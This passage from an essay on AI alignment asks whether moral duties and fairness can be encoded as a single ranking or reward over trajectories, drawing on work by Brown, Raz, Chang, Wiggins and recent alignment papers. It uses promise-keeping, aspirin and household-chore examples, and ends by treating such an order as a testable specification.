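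In an MDP with Abe as the agent this is easy, because his breach is one of his actions while the others' breaches appear only in the states. But it causes trouble for a social grounding. Abe ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise and the others break theirs above the reverse, and Bert, by the same rule, ranks the reverse higher. The discordance measure would count this as a disagreement about what promise-keeping means, although Abe and Bert accept the same duty. Describing outcomes in terms of "my promises" instead of "Abe's promises" would remove the apparent disagreement. Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends the related view that duties of this kind are consistent with a value that is the same for everyone.

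Sometimes a ranking can match a duty only by implying something odd. Suppose Abe will have to break a promise on each of the next two days unless he breaks one today. A strict duty requires him to keep today's promise, but ranking runs by the number of promises he breaks favours breaking it. If he can break at most one promise a day and nothing is random, a reward of −1 per broken promise and a discount factor of 0.5 reproduce the duty. Breaking today's promise gives a total reward of −1, while breaking the other two gives −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75. But this ranking also treats breaking one promise today as worse than breaking promises on any number of later days, which people who accept the duty need not believe.

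Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the recipe cannot represent some theories. Brown breaks maximising the good into separate conditions and describes theories that violate each one. One condition rules out moral dilemmas. If Abe has promised the same evening to two people, a theory might hold that he acts wrongly whatever he does. But a weak order over finitely many outcomes always ranks at least one highest, so under the recipe some act is always permissible.

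Permissions cause the opposite difficulty. Suppose you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one. Intuitively, you may either take the aspirin or give it away. A single ranking permits both only if the outcomes tie, which is implausible because the aspirin relieves more pain if you take it. One solution in the encyclopedia uses two rankings, by overall good and by the good of others, and forbids an act only if some alternative outranks it on both. In another of its cases, two tablets could relieve either your moderate pain or that of two strangers. The table assigns illustrative numbers to both cases:

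| Case | Act | Overall good | Good of others | Overall good, with your own counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aspirin | Take it | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| One aspirin | Give it away | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two tablets | Take both | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Two tablets | Give them away | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under the two rankings, you may do either act in the aspirin case. In the other case, giving the tablets away is better on both rankings, so under the theory you may not take them, although intuitively you may. If the last column replaces overall good, you may do either act in both cases, but the encyclopedia acknowledges that a factor of ten seems arbitrary. Either way, the permission depends on two rankings that can conflict, and Definition 3.1 allows only one ranking per label.

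Even when a ranking matches the verdicts, critics object that it explains them wrongly. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* argues that whether we should recast theories of duty as rankings matters more than whether we can. The philosopher Paul Hurley argues that recasting Kantian and Aristotelian ethics this way either leaves out features that affect the verdicts or no longer yields a substantive form of consequentialism. Only the first possibility should worry a designer, who needs the right verdicts but doesn't need the theory behind them to be consequentialist.

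*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) finds a similar problem in engineering. Its logic derives an agent's obligations from utilities, so if a designer starts with an obligation and constructs a utility that makes obeying it optimal, the derivation is circular. The paper therefore keeps the agent's mission separate from its obligations. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the agent likewise maximises reward subject to an obligation. The learning rule must also account for the obligation. In one experiment, a shield blocked the agent from entering forbidden states, but the agent learned only from reward and never learned to avoid those states by itself.

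### Preferred because fairer, or fairer because preferred

If you ask people why they rank AB above AA, they will probably say that AB is fairer. If "fairer" only means "higher in the ranking", they have only restated the ranking. Socrates raises the classic version of this problem in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

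Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from their values. In their three-stage model of a decision, people evaluate the options by each value, weigh these evaluations against one another where they can, and then decide. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the opposite approach, in which developers substitute preferences for values, to the economic theory of revealed preference.

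This criticism applies less to the two 2026 papers than to methods that learn from a single overall preference. Ordering behaviour separately for each value and then weighting the values closely resembles the first two stages, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention multi-objective reinforcement learning as one way to implement their model. But defining fairness by asking people "Which is fairer?" is circular. People must already understand "fair" to answer, so the order cannot be what they understand.

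Choosing the questions takes the same understanding. Edelman and colleagues give the example of integrity. To find out whether people value it, we have to ask about cases such as keeping a promise under pressure, and we would not know to ask that without having the concept. Similarly, a designer who varies only the number of tasks will never discover that consent matters to fairness.

Defining fairness by a ranking also makes it hard to say that the ranking was wrong. A household might always have thought it fair for the daughter to do all the chores, until its members argued about it and changed their minds. They would now say the old arrangement had always been unfair. But if their ranking defined fairness, the arrangement was fair at the time and the word has since changed its meaning. Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that the rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary shift in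 a model that contains only preferences.

Defenders of preference-based accounts usually reply by idealising the preferences. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, above all when we fully imagine what it is like. On a similar account of fairness, the fairer arrangement is the one people would rank higher if they vividly imagined everyone's position, so the household could have been wrong. Edelman and colleagues object that deciding which conditions are good enough takes a value judgement. The objection shows that preferences alone cannot define fairness, but they may still be part of the definition. David Wiggins held that neither values nor our responses to them come first, since we understand a value partly through the responses it deserves and those responses partly through the value. This position suits a designer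 because it treats people's comparisons as good evidence about fairness without making them infallible.

In some choices, neither option may be better before someone chooses. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that when options are incommensurable, or incomparable, reason permits either and people just pick one. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concludes that preference data are unreliable in such cases. If someone goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona after a hard choice, the trip does not show that they preferred Lisbon. Ruth Chang also argues that people can create new reasons by committing to an option, in which case the ranking partly results from the choice.

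Chang also holds that things can be compared only in some respect. A question that names fairness specifies that respect, which favours the order-first method. But equal shares, need and past effort all bear on fairness, and people may be unable to weigh them against one another.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align AI systems with norms suited to their social roles than with preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* responds that these norms can also be incommensurable, and that preference data will probably remain important because there is so much of it.

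### The order as a specification

On a more modest reading, an order over trajectories specifies which behaviour an agent should treat as fairer in one decision problem, without analysing the meaning of "fairness". People can test the order by judging new pairs of trajectories themselves. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues claim something close to this. They hypothesise that their model can represent the results of human deliberation precisely enough for artificial agents, even if the humans reasoned in some other way, and they plan to test this hypothesis in real-world settings.

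On this reading, the proposal avoids the objection about explanation. An order can show which rota is fairer without making it fairer, just as scales show which of two parcels is heavier without making it heavier. People need to understand "fair" before they can compare rotas, but that is not a problem, because the designer wants to capture that understanding.

A specification of duties only has to give the right verdicts, so it doesn't matter if the ranking would be a strange theory of why promises bind us. The ranking still fails where no single weak order gives the right verdicts, as in the aspirin case.

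The modest reading does not extend to other decision problems, so a designer who reuses an order's underlying rule elsewhere has to test it again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function in narrow settings without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade off their values. An app that assigns household chores may operate in such a setting, but a general assistant that has to be "fair" in whatever situation comes up does not.

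The objection about motives, consent and options still applies in full, because it concerns the accuracy of the specification. If people judge two cases with identical records differently, no order over records can match both judgements. Designers can check for this before training by showing people the trajectory AA next to AB, once after telling them that A volunteered and once after telling them that B threatened A. If people's ranking of the two trajectories changes, the states or actions need to record something about consent.
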